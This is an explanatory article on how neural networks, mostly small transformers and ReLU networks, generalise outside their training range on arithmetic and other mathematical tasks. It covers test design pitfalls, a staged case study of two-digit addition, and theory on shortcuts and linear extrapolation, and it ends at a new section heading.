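# Out-of-distribution generalisation of neural networks on mathematical tasks

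## What does it mean for a network to generalise on a mathematical task?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. To train one, a researcher collects examples, each an input with its right answer, and runs an optimisation procedure that adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match those answers. Generalisation is how well the trained network does on inputs outside that collection. On a mathematical task, such as adding two numbers or finding the eigenvalues of a matrix, the new inputs can resemble the training examples or differ from them systematically, with longer numbers, a different modulus or a bigger matrix. Getting right answers on inputs that differ in this way is called out-of-distribution generalisation, and it is much harder.

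The small network in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) adds two whole numbers modulo a prime p, meaning that it finds the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Its formula is f(x) = V·ReLU(Wx). The input x is a list of zeros and ones that encodes the two numbers, and W and V are tables of weights. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The network outputs p scores, one for each possible remainder, and the highest score gives the answer. Without ReLU, the two tables would multiply into one, and the network could compute only linear functions. ReLU lets the network compute functions made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and enough pieces can approximate almost any curve over a limited range.

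Most of the networks relevant here are transformers, the type behind language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers to find the largest number that divides two others, and encoded the pair (8, 12) as the five tokens +, 8, +, 1, 2. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer updates the list at every position using information from the other positions. This mechanism is largely insensitive to order, so the network also needs a positional encoding, which marks where each token is in the sequence. For large integers, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, used two learned markers per digit, one for the integer's place in the sequence and one for the digit's place in the integer. Training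 never adjusts a learned marker for a place that doesn't occur in the training data, which suggests one reason why longer inputs are harder for transformers.

### Same function, different inputs

Each problem x has a correct answer f(x) and appears in the training data with probability P(x), where P is the training distribution. An in-distribution test draws new problems from P. Researchers usually create one by setting aside a random share of the examples before training, which is called a random hold-out. An out-of-distribution test draws problems from a different distribution, but the correct answer f(x) to each problem stays the same.

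Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes it as a change in the distribution of inputs between training and test while the conditional distribution of the answer given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them. Someone has to decide that a cartoon cat still counts as a cat. Mathematics requires no such decision, because addition has the same definition for fifty-digit numbers as for two-digit numbers. Each pair of numbers has only one sum, so P(y|x) gives that answer probability 1.

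A test can be out of distribution even when its inputs stay within the range of the training data. Charton trained networks to compute the greatest common divisor of two integers drawn uniformly from 1 to 1,000,000. The greatest common divisor of such a pair is k with probability 6/(π²k²), so about 61% of pairs have the answer 1. On a test set with the same distribution, a network that read its numbers in base 10 got 84.7% right. A second test set kept the same function and range but changed the weighting, so that each answer from 1 to 100 appeared about equally often. On that set, the network was right for only 13 of the 100 answers.

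The meaning of "generalise" varies between fields. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026), which deals with models of physical systems, uses the word only for accuracy outside the training region, and notes that mainstream machine learning uses it differently. In most of machine learning, a good score on a random hold-out set counts as generalisation.

### Memorisation, shortcut and rule

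The network scored 84.7% on random pairs while getting only 13 of 100 greatest common divisors right, because those 13 are the correct answers for about 84% of random pairs. In base 10, a number's last digits show whether it is divisible by 2, 4, 5, 10 or 25, and the network had learned to check those digits. For a pair whose greatest common divisor is 15 it answered 5, and for a pair whose greatest common divisor is 7 it answered 1. There are 10¹² possible pairs, and the network was right on many that were not in its training data, so it had not just memorised its examples, but it had not learned to compute greatest common divisors either.

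A network can answer correctly by memorisation, by a shortcut or by the rule. Memorisation means storing particular training examples with their answers, and on its own it fails on new examples. A shortcut is a procedure that gives the right answer on the training distribution but not in every regime. The rule is the function or procedure that gives the right answer in every regime, such as Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors.

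*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same possibilities as nested sets. Some of the functions a network could compute fit the training data, some of those also pass an in-distribution test, and fewer still also pass an out-of-distribution test. In the paper's toy example, a network had to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each separated the two classes in training, and more pictures from the same source would not have shown which of these features to use.

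The distinction between memorisation and a shortcut can disappear when the trained range is small. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the task of recognising strings that consist of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Suppose the training data contain every string of up to four symbols, of which only 01 and 0011 are valid. A network that stores those two strings and rejects everything else makes no mistakes in training, but it wrongly rejects 000111. No in-distribution test can reveal this error, because the training data already include every string of up to four symbols.

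Yang and colleagues also compared two networks that scored the same within the trained range of lengths but not beyond it. Both were six-layer transformers trained to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 10, using written-out calculations of at most 595 tokens. One network had access to the whole calculation so far, and the other only to the subproblem it was working on. On new expressions in the upper half of the trained length range, both scored 99.6%. On calculations between one and a half times and twice the training limit, the network with full access scored 14.2%, while the one with restricted access still scored 99.6%.

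Functions that fit the same data on one range can give different answers on another. Inductive bias is whatever makes a network favour one of these functions over the others, including its architecture, the data format and the training method.

### Why mathematics suits such tests

In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019), Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues built a large set of school-level questions. They chose mathematics because addition obeys the same rules in every context, and because a program can generate unlimited questions with far better guarantees of correct answers than questions from human volunteers would offer. The program's settings can also be adjusted. They generated two million training questions for each question type. Their "interpolation" tests used new questions of the trained kind, while their "extrapolation" tests moved a setting beyond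 its training range, for example to larger numbers or to more functions nested inside one another. They scored by exact match, so an answer counted only if every character was right.

On mathematical tasks, researchers can control and measure how test inputs differ from the training data. For example, they can train a network on six-digit numbers and test it on twelve-digit ones. With images, the difference is a matter of judgement, and two researchers could disagree about how different a cartoon is from the photographs in a training set.

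These advantages are weaker for some tasks. An elliptic curve is a certain kind of cubic equation, and examples come from catalogues that took mathematicians years to compute. The collection in *Murmurations, Mestre–Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves* (2026) holds 1,536,784 curves, which is plenty for training, but a researcher can't easily generate curves far beyond its limit. For differential equations, the reference answer is usually a numerical approximation, and accurate ones take a lot of computation. Models are therefore scored by the size of their error rather than by exact match.

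### The kinds of regime

A parameter regime is a set of problems marked out by the value of some quantity. The quantities that researchers vary most often are these:

- Size of number. The experiments in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) trained models on one range of integers and tested them on larger and smaller ones, for instance by asking for the biggest number in a list drawn from 151 to 200.
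- Number of digits. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), one training method used numbers of at most three digits for addition and five for multiplication, and the tests used much longer ones. Right answers on inputs longer than any in training are called length generalisation.
- Modulus. Tao and colleagues trained transformers to continue sequences in which each number is a multiple of the last plus a constant, reduced modulo m, and then tested them on values of m that training had left out.
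- Matrix size. In the benchmark of Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, one task is to find the rank of a matrix, and the size of the matrix sets the difficulty: training stays at or below a cutoff and testing goes above it.
- Matrix spectrum, meaning how the eigenvalues spread out. Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, trained a network on 5×5 matrices whose eigenvalues follow a semicircle-shaped distribution. It found the eigenvalues of new matrices of that kind 100% of the time, and of 5×5 matrices with uniformly distributed eigenvalues 34% of the time.
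- Conductor, a whole number attached to an elliptic curve that roughly measures its arithmetic complexity. The authors of *Machine-Learning Arithmetic Curves* (2020) trained a classifier on curves from one range of conductors and checked it on another.
- Equation coefficient. Mou, Lu and Lin (2026), in *Neural-POD*, trained on a model of fluid flow with viscosities between 0.005 and 0.01 and tested it at 0.004.
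- Number of reasoning steps. Yang and colleagues also limited training to calculations nested at most ten levels deep, and tested on deeper ones.

For a transformer that reads numbers digit by digit, a number's size and its number of digits are distinct, though for a person they are nearly the same. Going from 100 to 999 puts no digit in a new position, but going from 999 to 1000, an increase of only one, does.

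### Three grades of novelty

A test problem can be new in more than one way. Suppose a network is given two numbers, x and m, and has to return the remainder when x is divided by m. In this example, x ranges from 0 to 999 and m from 5 to 20, and the training set excludes m = 13 entirely and contains a random nine tenths of the remaining pairs.

| What is new | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
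| The example, with a familiar m | 347 divided by 7 | 4 |
| A held-out value of m, inside the trained range | 347 divided by 13 | 9 |
| A beyond-range value of m | 347 divided by 29 | 28 |

With m = 7 the test is in-distribution. The pair (347, 7) happened to be in the tenth of the pairs held out of training, but the network has seen hundreds of other numbers divided by 7. It could pass by learning fifteen separate procedures, one for each trained modulus, without learning division in general. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) points out that a random split also leaves most test examples close to some training example. The network may therefore only need to interpolate. The addition task in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* is also in-distribution, because the prime p never changes and the test consists of the pairs left out of training.

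With m = 13 the fifteen procedures are no help, because none of them is for 13. Neighbouring moduli don't help much either. Dividing 347 by 12 or by 14 leaves 11, but dividing it by 13 leaves 9, so averaging the neighbouring answers would be wrong. Success on a held-out modulus is therefore fairly strong evidence that the network has learned something more general than a set of separate tricks. The same grade of novelty can be much less demanding in other tasks. *Hypernetwork-Parameterized Spatially Adaptive Neural Operators for PDE Learning* (2026) trained a network on one equation with diffusion coefficients of 0.0005 and 0.002, then tested it at 0.001. Solutions of such an equation tend to change gradually with the coefficient, so a network that interpolates between the two training values may come close. The network beat its rivals at 0.001, which the paper presents as a sign that it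 learned something transferable. It may have, but good interpolation would produce the same result.

With m = 29 there is a further obstacle, because the right answer is 28 and no remainder in training was larger than 19. A network with one output score for each of the answers 0 to 19 could not give this answer even if it had learned division perfectly. Values of m below the training range also count as outside it, but m = 3 would not pose this problem because all its remainders appeared in training.

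*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) defines "beyond the range" for several parameters at once. The test value must lie outside the convex hull of the training values, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. With one parameter, the hull is the interval from the smallest value to the largest. In the paper's example, a cannon's recorded shots have speeds from 30 to 60, but hitting the target requires a speed of 65. With two parameters, the hull can be smaller than the separate ranges suggest. If training pairs small x with small m and large x with large m, then a large x with a small m may lie outside the hull even though each value is within its own training range.

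The grade also depends on which parameter one considers. In one set of tests, Tao and colleagues used a fixed modulus that had appeared in training, but multipliers and added constants that training had excluded.

### What "unseen" can mean

Published claims about "unseen parameters" may refer to values held out from within the training range or to values beyond it. The unseen moduli of Tao and colleagues are held-out values. In one experiment, they tested on 1800, 2048 and 2352 after training on moduli up to 2457 with those three removed. The unseen coefficient of 0.001 in the diffusion experiment is also a held-out value. Mou and colleagues use "unseen" both for viscosities inside their interval of 0.005 to 0.01, which they label in-distribution, and for 0.004, which is 20% below the interval and which they label out-of-distribution. Li, Zahr and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning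 for Multi-Fidelity Multiscale Model Closure...*, avoid the confusion by using separate names for equations that were only left out of training and equations whose parameters lie outside the training ranges.

When a quantity varies continuously, whether a new value is in-distribution depends on how the training values were chosen. If the training viscosities are drawn at random from across an interval, another random draw from that interval is an in-distribution test, even though that exact value never appeared in training. But if training uses only two fixed values, a third value between them is out-of-distribution. Papers would usually describe both cases as testing on an unseen value within the trained range.

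## How is a test on an unseen regime built, and what can spoil it?

To test whether a network that adds short numbers can also add long ones, a researcher has to decide which quantity to vary, which values to train on, how to keep the test values out of training, how to score the answers, what to compare the score with, and how many times to repeat the training. A mistake in any of these decisions can produce a score that is a poor measure of generalisation.

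Saxton and colleagues set an early pattern in 2019 by testing interpolation and extrapolation separately. Their best network, a transformer with 30 million weights, got 76% of the interpolation questions right and 50% of the extrapolation questions. The two averages cover different types of question, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of leaving the training range. Polynomial differentiation, for example, appears only in the interpolation test. A fair measure of the drop would compare the same types of question inside and outside the range.

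### Choosing the parameter and the training range

The result can depend on which parameter the test takes beyond its training range. The networks of Saxton and colleagues did well at adding larger integers than they had seen in training, but failed completely at adding more integers at once, so it would be misleading to say without qualification that they extrapolate on addition.

A larger value of the parameter doesn't always make a problem harder. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) grouped addition problems by their carry chains, which are runs of neighbouring columns that each pass a carry to the next. Three versions of a language model scored between 96.8% and 100% on the problems with the longest chains, better than on any other group. They did worst, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on sums whose digits suggest a long chain but don't produce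 one. A test with only long chains would have missed the models' trouble with carries.

A network may also have seen very few examples from some parts of its training range. If a program draws whole numbers of up to 40 digits uniformly, about 90% of them have exactly 40 digits, and only one in a billion has 31 or fewer. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, avoided this when they trained transformers to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit. Their program chose the length first, then drew a number of that length. Some inputs within the training range can still be rare, such as a sum of seven 1s. Saxton and colleagues trained networks on sums of up to ten random integers, and the networks correctly added as many as six 1s but gave 6 as the sum of seven.

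A test is more informative if it covers more than one distance from the training range. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) trained language models to add numbers of at most n digits. Their near test used n+1 and n+2 digits, and their far test n+3 and n+4. With n = 6, the small model SmolLM-135M scored 94.67% within the training range, 15.85% on the near test and zero on the far test. A version with a special input and output system for digit columns scored 99.30%, 59.27% and 1.47%. Judged only on the near test, this second version would have looked like a partial success at learning addition. Nearly all of its improvement over the first would have been missed if the models had taken only the far test.

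### Keeping the test values out of training

Limiting the range of the training data is enough to build a beyond-range test. A test on held-out values needs more care, because the training data can exclude a test problem but still contain an equivalent one.

The easiest kind of overlap to deal with is a test question that repeats a training question. Saxton and colleagues couldn't rely on comparing strings to find repeats, because the same question can be worded differently. Instead, they built their generator so that no test question had a probability above one in 100 million. With two million training questions per type, at most 2% of the test questions could have appeared in training.

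Close neighbours are harder to exclude. *Arithmetic with Language Models* used numbers from 0 to 127 written in binary, and replaced the random hold-out with two others. One removed all 4,096 pairs in which both numbers lay between 32 and 95. The other removed the 4,096 pairs whose binary digits differed in the fewest places from those of one chosen pair. The two methods remove different kinds of neighbour because numbers that are close in value can look very different in binary. For example, 63 and 64 are written 0111111 and 1000000, which differ in every digit.

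Symmetry can put the answers to test questions into the training set, which is easy to overlook. Yudin (2026), in *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, randomly split all 9,409 ordered pairs of numbers modulo 97 evenly between training and test. Because a + b equals b + a, about half of the test pairs also appeared in training in reverse order. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) kept only one ordering of each pair, for addition modulo 53, and the best test accuracy was 0.85. This also roughly halved the data. Raising the modulus to 75 restored the number of examples and raised accuracy substantially, though not to 1, so the smaller data set probably accounts for part of the shortfall.

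Symmetry in the training set can also lower a test score. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) studied kernel machines, which are not neural networks and predict from a measure of similarity to the training examples. They trained one on every sum modulo 61 except the doubles, such as 5 + 5, so the training set was symmetric under swapping the two numbers. The machine got none of the doubles right. When they moved one randomly chosen sum from training to the test, which broke the symmetry, accuracy rose to 98%. Moving sums in mirrored pairs, such as 3 + 5 with 5 + 3, kept the symmetry and didn't help, however many they moved, so breaking the symmetry mattered more than the amount of data.

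Equivalent formulas take more varied forms. *Simplifying Polylogarithms with Machine Learning* (2022) trained transformers to simplify expressions in a family of special functions. It replaced every constant with the same placeholder and looked for matches between the training and test sets. For one task, 92% of the test expressions had no match in the training set. The paper also notes that two expressions may differ only in the order of their terms.

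### Scoring the answers

For whole numbers, exact match is usually the right main score, because partial credit can give a useless answer a high score. *Number Cookbook* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers 425.925535321 when the right answer is 31415.92653582. Lined up at the decimal point, eight of the thirteen digits match, so the digit score is 62%, even though the answer is too small by a factor of about 74. Padding inflates digit scores further. If a program pads every answer with zeros to 20 places and the true sums have three digits, a network that outputs only zeros gets at least 85% of the places right. Barman and colleagues rejected padded digit scores for this reason.

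Exact match is biased against longer answers, because they offer more chances for error. A network that gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get 94% of six-digit answers right but only 37% of hundred-digit ones. The score can therefore fall with length even if accuracy on each digit stays the same. SmolLM's decline was much too steep to be explained this way, since its score fell by nearly 80 points when the maximum answer length grew from seven digits to nine.

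When the answers are real numbers, such as eigenvalues, researchers usually accept any answer within a tolerance. A tolerance can hide the errors that matter when the answers are whole numbers. For example, 782 + 289 = 1071, and an answer of 1061 is less than 1% off but has the wrong tens digit. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024), which reports relative error alongside exact match, notes that relative error gives most weight to the length of the answer and its leading digits.

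Finer scores are still useful for diagnosis because they can reveal patterns that exact match alone would not. Zhao and colleagues tracked the error at each digit place while transformers learned to add four numbers below 1,000. The networks learned the leading digit first and the units last, the reverse of the school method.

### Baselines that do without the rule

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a much simpler method would get. When some answers are more common than others, the simplest baseline is to always give the most common one. In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained transformers to decide whether a whole number up to 10¹³ is squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. Each input listed the number's remainders on division by the first 100 primes. Always guessing "squarefree" is right 60.79% of the time, and the best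 network scored 70.64% on a random hold-out.

Gaining those ten points takes very little mathematics. A second network, given only the remainders on division by 2 and 3, scored 70.1%. About 81% of odd numbers are squarefree, compared with only 41% of even numbers, so guessing that every odd number is squarefree and every even number is not gives about 70% accuracy.

The same paper shows how similar scores can mean different things. The Möbius function is 0 for numbers that aren't squarefree, and otherwise 1 or −1 according to whether the number of prime factors is even or odd. A network scored 50.98%, well above the 39.2% from always guessing 0. When Lowry-Duda restricted training and testing to squarefree numbers, accuracy was about the same, but this was no better than chance because there were now only two equally common answers. Everything the first network had learned concerned which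 numbers are squarefree. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, also concludes that a network may be able to learn squarefreeness but not the sign.

Researchers can reduce the skew when they build the data. Saxton and colleagues noticed that random expressions often equal zero, since a single zero factor makes a whole product zero. So for most question types, they sampled the answer first and worked backwards to a question.

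A more demanding baseline implements a specific shortcut that the network might be using. Language models write a sum from left to right, although carries come from the right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that the models look just one column ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add to 9, so whether the hundreds column receives a carry depends on the units, two columns away, and a method that looks one column ahead has to guess. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that this method would get the first digit right in 97.4% of two-number sums. The language models Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B scored 97.1% and 94.6%.

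That agreement is less close than it appears, because the calculation treats the 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, 10 of every 100 pairs add up to 9, so the baseline is 95%. Better evidence comes from small test sets that Baeumel and colleagues built around particular carries. Both models did well on sums where one column determines the carry and badly on sums where the tens digits add up to 9. Those difficult sums are too rare in a random test to lower the score much.

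### Repeating the training

Two training runs with the same data and settings still differ in their random starting weights, and usually in the order of the examples. These differences have little effect on most in-distribution scores but can have a large effect outside the training range. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained networks with a step-by-step memory to keep a running total modulo 5 over sequences of 1 to 40 numbers. Seven runs of their basic design averaged 98.8% accuracy at length 40. At length 80 they ranged from 33% to 87%, where guessing would give 20%, so reporting only one run would misrepresent the method.

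In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), networks learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits alongside related tasks of up to 32 digits. Five runs used identical data, but only some could then add numbers of 17 to 32 digits, a difference the paper attributes to the starting weights alone. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), some of ten runs came close to perfect on 100-digit addition while others fell far short.

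Out-of-distribution scores vary between runs and within a run, so researchers may be tempted to pick the run or checkpoint that scores best. The reported score would then be too high, because the test data helped to choose the network. Goo and colleagues used the network after 40,000 training steps and, as a check, also reported results for the one with the lowest error on new sequences of the trained length.

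### A worked case with two-digit addition

In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) applied most of these precautions to a tiny transformer that has one layer and represents each token with 16 numbers. The model was trained on all 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056.

Column addition relies on 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 digit transitions, each of which maps two digits and an incoming carry to the digit to write down and the carry to pass on. The two-digit sums contain all 200. Shintani first split these sums in several ways and measured how well a baseline could do by looking up transitions from the training part. A second version of the baseline could also swap the two numbers.

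| Sums in the test part | Lookup | Lookup with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New pairs of units digits | 0.000 | 0.850 |
| New combinations of tens digits and carry | 0.000 | 0.701 |
| Sustained chains of carries | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Trained sums in the opposite order | 0.091 | 1.000 |

The random fifth tests only whether a network has learned the 200 facts and how to carry. The last row shows the symmetry problem most clearly, because the lookup baseline fails the test but passes it trivially once it can swap the numbers. The carry-chain split blocks both baselines, but it does this by leaving needed transitions out of training, so a network might fail simply because it lacks those facts.

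Shintani's main experiment avoids that ambiguity. The network trained on all 10,000 sums, so it had every fact it would need for longer numbers. When tested on two-digit sums from training, in the same format, it got 92.0% right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with a leading zero, as in 049+007=0056, it got 0.08% right, or four of 5,000 problems across five runs of 1,000 each.

The arithmetic hadn't changed. If Shintani had gone straight to real three-digit sums such as 241+320, the score of 0.0002 would have looked like a failure to extend addition to larger numbers, when the network couldn't even handle the new layout. A change of format can easily be mistaken for a change of regime, because longer numbers nearly always come with a new layout.

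Yudin found the same weakness in a transformer that added modulo 97. It scored 99.0% when the sum was at the very start of the text and 0.7% when filler text pushed the sum eight characters to the right. Training with sums at positions 10 to 70 fixed the problem at those positions, with a score of 97.7% at position 64, but the score at position 0 was then only 5.7%. The first network's overall score on this test was 14.9%, which doesn't reflect its performance at any position because it averages 99% at one position and about 1% at six others.

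Shintani tried several other positional encodings, but the network got at most 0.06% of the rewritten sums right with any of them. Two of the encodings raised the share of individual characters it predicted correctly from 20% to 33% and 36%, but it got no complete answer right with either. Adding the three-digit layout to the training data raised the score to 44.3%, but this is not an out-of-distribution result because the network had then trained on the sums in the test.

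### Separating the later failures

Even after training on the new layout, the network got almost no real three-digit sums right. This may be because both numbers in every training example were below 100, so the hundreds digit of the answer was 1 if the tens column produced a carry and 0 if it didn't. A network that writes only the carry in the hundreds place can be right on every training example, but for 241 + 320 it will write 0 there instead of 5.

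To check this, Shintani added training examples aimed at the hundreds digit, and gave a control network the same amount of extra training on repeats of familiar sums. The targeted examples reversed the preference for the flag digit, which remained strong in the control. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the share of answers with both the thousands and hundreds digits right rose from 0.02% to 69%, compared with 0.1% for the control, so extra practice can't explain the change. Exact match rose only from zero to 3.3%, so the repair would have looked like a failure on that measure alone.

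The network now often produced the right upper digits but the wrong lower ones. Shintani took a network with the carry problem already reduced and trained copies of it on four extra sets of equal size. On sums with a carry into the hundreds, exact match was 41.6% for the control, 41.4% with examples that taught only the upper digits, 51.2% with examples that taught the lower digits, and 70.0% with examples that taught the lower digits together with the right upper ones. Upper-digit practice alone did not help, so the missing skill was combining the parts. The combined examples also beat lower-digit practice in all five paired runs of a larger network with two layers and 32 numbers per token.

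Among the larger network's remaining wrong answers that had the correct upper digits, 95% to 97% were wrong only in the tens digit. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Examples aimed at this error raised exact match from 66.4% to 82.2% on sums of 1,000 or more, and did better than the control in nine of ten paired runs.

The added examples gave the network practice with the upper digits that two-digit sums can't provide, so these later scores don't measure extrapolation from two-digit sums. They are useful for diagnosis, because they show that the original near-zero score came from at least four separate problems, each visible only after Shintani had reduced the one before it.

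The study's main limit is the size of its models. The smaller one didn't fully fit its training set, and some of its errors may come from lack of capacity. Shintani didn't test a range of model sizes, training settings or number formats, and inferred the carry flag from the network's outputs and attention patterns without tracing it through the weights. A much larger model also failed outside its training range. Barman and colleagues trained Lucie-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, on additions of up to 30 digits. It scored 98.60% within that range, 13.60% on their near test and 2.29% on their far test. They didn't break those errors down by digit and carry, so we don't know whether a model of that size fails in the same four stages.

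## When does a perfect fit on one range settle the answers on another?

Shintani's 10,000 training sums fit both addition and a procedure that writes only the carry in the hundreds place, so even perfect accuracy on them cannot show which of the two a network has learned. The network's answers outside the training range depend on which of the fitting functions it learned, and mathematicians know a good deal about this for simple networks and idealised transformers.

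### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined an operation, quus, that gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if both are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. So 68 plus 57 is 125, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Kripke imagined someone who had never added a number as large as 57, and asked what makes it true that this person had been adding and not computing quus.

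A neural network could train on all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56 and get every one right, and its answers would fit both plus and quus. Quus matches plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so testing on a random sample held out from these pairs can't distinguish the two either. Only a pair with a number of at least 57 can, and it could still leave variants that switch to 5 at a thousand or a million.

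Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) argue in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that extrapolation is an ill-posed problem because the true function could behave in infinitely many ways outside the training range. They make the problem manageable by considering only functions with an explicit formula and favouring those that take little information to write down. Extrapolation always needs some restriction of this kind. In a neural network, the restriction comes from the inductive bias, which may not favour the right function.

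### Why the shortest rule can be a shortcut

The obvious reply to Kripke's puzzle is that quus is needlessly complicated. A learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its examples would choose plus. This method, known as minimum description length, works well on new examples from the training distribution.

Yang and colleagues use a standard guarantee for such a learner in their paper on recursive language models. Suppose some rule of L bits fits the data perfectly, and the learner sees n random training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error rate on new examples is at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is about 0.7%. The guarantee holds because there are few short rules, at most 2ᵏ of k bits or less, and a rule that is wrong on a share p of inputs has only a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of fitting all n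 examples.

None of this reasoning applies to inputs from outside the training distribution. For the strings of 0s followed by equally many 1s, where the training data had only two valid examples, listing those two can be shorter than stating the general rule. In another example from the same paper, the inputs are graphs with two marked points, which are opposite each other on a ring in the positive training examples and on two separate rings in the negative ones. The rule "the two points are connected" fits every example and is simpler than the intended rule, but it gives the wrong answer for a ring on which the points are neighbours.

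A wider training range would help with the strings but not with the graphs. Each time the maximum length rises by two, the list of valid strings gains one entry while the general rule stays the same size, so the list eventually becomes the longer description. The connection shortcut doesn't grow, so bigger rings of the same two kinds would never rule it out.

A rule's length also depends on the language used to describe it. If quus were a basic operation, plus would have to be defined as quus with an exception for large numbers, and would be the longer rule. Yang and colleagues allow any assignment of lengths that doesn't give short descriptions to too many rules, and a quus-based language could meet that condition. "Prefer the shortest rule" therefore isn't a definite bias until the language is fixed. For a network, the architecture and training method fix the language implicitly.

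To test whether real transformers take such shortcuts, Yang and colleagues planted some in their nested arithmetic task. During training, a signal elsewhere in the written-out calculation always matched the final answer, but in the test it no longer did. In one version, the signal was a number returned by a deeply nested step. The transformer that could read the whole calculation scored 100% on new examples like those in training but 7.0% on the test, where it gave the planted number 92.7% of the time. The transformer that could read only its current subproblem, and so never saw the signal, scored 87.3% on the test. In another version, the signal was whether the answer stood at an odd or an even position. There, the transformer that could read the whole calculation scored 9.7% on the test, and the other scored 99.7%.

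The failing transformer could have represented the right rule. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer with the full view can imitate one with the restricted view by using a few extra layers. They also prove that if the full-view learner has found a rule shorter than any that uses only the subproblem, it solves at least one subproblem from its own training data in the original surroundings but gets it wrong when the subproblem stands alone.

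### Straight lines outside the data

For networks that take ordinary numbers as inputs, the bias can be described geometrically. A ReLU network computes a function with finitely many flat pieces, so in any direction there is a last piece that goes on forever. This doesn't determine where the last piece begins, which could be a long way out, after the network has followed the true function for some distance.

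Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that a perfect fit on one range does not guarantee correct answers on another, because a two-layer ReLU network becomes nearly linear far from the origin. At distance t from the origin in a fixed direction, the slope of the network's output differs from a constant by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes that the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a suitable scale, and trains by gradient descent on squared error in infinitely small steps. Those assumptions are strong, so Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. When they fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training data, R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) was always above 0.99. The predictions began to straighten almost immediately outside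 the training range.

Suppose a network fits y = x² perfectly for x between −1 and 1, then continues beyond x = 1 in a straight line with slope 2, matching the curve's slope at that point. At x = 3 it gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, but the true value is 9. At x = 10 it gives 19, but the true value is 100. The error is (x − 1)², so it keeps growing. Training on the range from −2 to 2 would improve the answer at x = 3 to 8, but the error would still grow further out. A real network's slope depends on its training data and may not be 2, but any straight line from the edge can meet the curve again at most once.

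If the true function is linear, the same bias is an advantage. Adding two real numbers is a linear function, and under the assumptions above, the sums of the four pairs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are enough to determine it everywhere. Xu and colleagues prove a more practical version with random examples. Given enough data, the network recovers a linear function if the training inputs include a connected region that covers every direction from the origin. A square centred on zero meets this condition, but a square of positive pairs doesn't. In their experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when some inputs had only one sign or when one input never changed.

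This doesn't apply to a transformer that adds numbers digit by digit. Its inputs are symbols, and because of carries, the digits of the sum aren't a linear function of the input digits.

A designer can overcome the straight-line bias by building the right non-linear step into the network. Xu and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring, and a two-layer network then extrapolated quadratic functions well. A four-layer network didn't, since squaring repeatedly produces polynomials of higher degree. They give a similar explanation for the success of graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph. A network can find the length of the shortest route to a point by taking the shortest distance to each neighbour, adding the length of the link from that neighbour, and choosing the smallest total. Only the addition is linear, so if the architecture already takes the minimum,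 training only has to supply the linear step, and the network can handle graphs larger than those it trained on. However, the designer has to know which non-linear step the task needs.

### Periodic functions and physical laws

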